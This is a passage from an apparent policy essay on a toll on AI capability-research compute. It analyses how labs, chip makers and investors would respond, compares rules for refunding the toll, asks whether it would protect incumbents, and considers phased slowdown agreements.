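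**A close follower** would find it easier to catch up under a progressive toll, while an equal cap on everyone could keep it in second place. In Gan's model, a lab a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning the commercial prize, and each rival has about 22%. Followers therefore have a strong reason to refuse a deal that preserves the leader's advantage. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants in a laboratory game chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, which is some evidence that followers also take more risks. A lower toll rate until they catch up might persuade them to join. Meta's opposition to a joint slowdown suggests that it would want more than that, though it did sign the accord.

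**A company that owns its chips and cloud**, such as Google, would owe as much as a company that rents if the toll covered all research compute, but it could rent its chips to customers instead. If an hour of research is worth $5 to Google and a customer would rent the chip for $3, stopping that research costs Google $2. It might still lose if the toll made its cloud customers buy less. Google would want the same rate for rented and owned chips, and payment for any work it did as a toll collector. Fudenberg and Koh recount that when Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis was asked in January whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused, he said "I think so". Google has not said what it would pay.

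**An open-weight developer** gives its models away, so it has less revenue from which to pay a toll. It could argue for an exemption by citing another of Gan's results, that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead and the labs would choose the same slow pace as under a common rule. But real developers publish late, keep some research private and can't stop foreign rivals from using what they publish. Releasing weights also doesn't reveal how a company trained them. A discount for publishing research methods immediately would be easier to justify than an exemption for open weights. There is little public evidence of what these developers would accept.

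**A start-up.** A tax-free allowance could exempt a start-up from the toll while the toll slowed its largest competitors. But a share limit could ruin it. Under a 15% cap, a start-up with 10,000 chips and no customers could use only 1,500 of them for capability research. It would need an exemption until it reached a certain size, and the limit would then have to phase in gradually so that the start-up had no reason to stop growing at the threshold. Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence signed the July statement on pacing, but that is weak evidence about start-ups in general.

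Nvidia, as a chip maker, would lose sales under a toll on all compute. A toll on research alone would hurt it less. A limit on research's share of compute might increase its sales, since a developer at the limit could expand its research only by buying more chips for other uses too. Nvidia could also sell the hardware that verifies compliance. It has accepted a 25% charge on some sales to China, but only because the alternative was a ban.

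**Investors awaiting a share sale.** A delay costs these investors money even if the company's eventual value doesn't change. At a 10% annual discount rate, waiting six more months to sell a $1 billion stake costs about $47 million. Investors who plan to sell soon also benefit less from a lower risk of catastrophe years later than a pension fund that holds shares in the whole economy. A published schedule that applied to every rival would at least let investors estimate the toll's cost before buying. The rise in Anthropic's shares after it delayed a training run is mildly encouraging, but its investors could already sell their shares on a public market. According to Axios, shares tied to AI make up about 40% of the stock market's value, so resistance could extend well beyond the companies' early backers.

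### Refunding the toll

Returning the money to developers would make a toll easier to accept. Sweden refunds its charge on nitrogen oxides to polluters in proportion to the energy they produce, and Norway has a fund that helps polluters pay for cleaner equipment. The rule for sharing the money affects who gains and how strongly the toll discourages research.

Suppose a leader with $80 billion in revenue pays a $6 billion toll and spends $2 billion on safety. A follower with $20 billion in revenue pays $3 billion and also spends $2 billion on safety. A start-up with no revenue pays $1 billion and spends $1 billion on safety. The government returns all $10 billion in tolls.

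| Refund rule | Leader | Follower | Start-up | What an extra $1 of toll really costs the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refund | pays $6.0 billion | pays $3.0 billion | pays $1.0 billion | $1.00 |
| By revenue | gains $2.0 billion | pays $1.0 billion | pays $1.0 billion | $0.20 |
| By safety spending | pays $2.0 billion | gains $1.0 billion | gains $1.0 billion | $0.60 |
| Equal shares | pays $2.7 billion | gains $0.3 billion | gains $2.3 billion | $0.67 |

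The last column matters most for delay. The leader has 80% of the industry's revenue, so it gets back 80 cents of every extra dollar it pays, and the toll hardly discourages its research. This problem is minor in an industry with hundreds of plants but serious in one with a handful of developers. The government could solve it by sharing each company's payment only among the others, so that every extra dollar of toll would cost the company that pays it a full dollar. If the others split each payment equally, the leader would pay a net $4 billion, while the follower would gain $0.5 billion and the start-up $3.5 billion.

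A refund based on revenue would appeal most to the leader. It would also reward developers for using chips to serve customers instead of for research, at least in the short run. Over time, research that produced a better model would increase a developer's revenue and therefore its refund. For pollution, the Frisch Centre's *Systems for refunding emissions payments* finds that refunds based on output require a higher fee than a plain tax to cut emissions by the same amount, while refunds based on spending on abatement (equipment that cuts pollution) require a lower one.

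The second finding doesn't apply well to AI. A filter on a chimney reduces the emissions that the fee covers, but safety research doesn't reduce the compute that a company uses for capability research, and may even lead it to use more. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% without limiting speed, the labs increase capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%. *Mechanism design for refunding emissions payment*, by Hagem, Holtsmark and Sterner, finds that both kinds of refund lead firms to rely too much on cleaner technology and too little on reducing output. Some governments may want that result from factories, but a toll on AI is meant to reduce the activity itself.

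Refunds for safety spending would also encourage companies to mislabel other spending as safety. In the example, another $100 million of safety spending would bring the leader an extra refund of about $118 million, so it would profit from relabelling almost anything. Limiting refunds to half of verified spending would fix this. Equal shares need no such checks, but the government would have to stop a company from splitting in two to collect twice. It would also have to set a minimum size, or thousands of tiny firms would apply.

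### Would a toll protect the leaders from competition?

Critics including Doctorow and Horowitz, whom Fudenberg and Koh cite, warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits. A toll could have this effect. Audits that cost $50 million a year would add 0.1% to the costs of a company that spends $50 billion, but 10% to those of one that spends $500 million. Incumbents also did their past research without paying a toll, so a newcomer that needed $4 billion of research to catch up would have to pay an extra $2 billion under a 50% toll.

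Who gains or loses depends largely on the toll's design. A large tax-free allowance, simple reports for small companies and rates that rise with research compute would place the toll mainly on the leaders, as in the three-band example. Charging only for research beyond the current frontier would protect newcomers further. Free permits based on past use would instead favor the leaders, as would an equal cap set so low that no challenger could overtake them.

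Even a well-designed toll would make it harder for a newcomer to overtake the leader, because the newcomer's rate would rise as it got close. But some protection of incumbents may slow the race. In Gan's model, labs accept delay in return for a smaller reduction in danger when there are fewer of them. A lab in a two-lab race accepts another month of delay if it reduces the total danger H by 0.05. With three labs, the reduction has to be 0.083, and with four, 0.106. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that consolidation improves welfare in some circumstances.

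This isn't a good reason to protect the current leaders, because a government could get much of the same benefit from a common limit on speed, which removes the gain from racing without reducing the number of firms that compete for customers. Favouring one developer because it seems more careful is also risky. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* finds that subsidizing a developer usually helps if it is much more safety-conscious than its rivals, but often reduces safety if it is only somewhat more safety-conscious.

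### Beginning with small steps

Developers that don't trust each other enough to accept a full toll might accept a small one and increase it together. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a post on LessWrong, takes arms control as its model. The United States and Russia, for example, had seven years to meet New START's limits on nuclear weapons.

The post suggests that each lab wait an extra two weeks before its next frontier release, then lengthen the interval by another two weeks after each release, up to perhaps 12 or 24 weeks. If a lab defected, the others could shorten their intervals again. For a lab that normally releases a model every six weeks, the next three releases would take 30 weeks instead of 18. Release dates are public, so the rule would be easy to check. But like Anthropic's pause in general releases, it would do little to slow research.

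The same method would work better with research compute. Suppose the two developers in the first example divide their agreement into ten equal steps, each worth a tenth of the original amounts. A developer that cheats on the first step earns 1.2 instead of 1. If its rival notices and they race from then on, it earns 0.6 on each of the other nine steps, for a total of 6.6, compared with 10 if it had cooperated throughout. The honest developer ends up with 5.8, only 0.2 less than if it had never joined.

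Under these assumptions, a developer gains from cheating only if it can hide it for at least seven of the ten steps. But small steps don't help on the last step, because neither developer then has any future cooperation to lose, so both have a reason to cheat. If they foresee this, the agreement may break down from the start. The growing overhang adds to the temptation to cheat.

Small steps also take time. Cutting capability research from 60% of compute to 15% in steps of five percentage points takes nine steps. At one step a quarter, the cut would take more than two years, which is too slow if AI starts to automate research in 2027. With the fortnightly compute reports that Dean and Larsen propose, the cut could take about four months, if auditors could check each report before the next step. The developers could agree to keep the limit in place, with no fixed end date, until a law with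 penalties replaced it.
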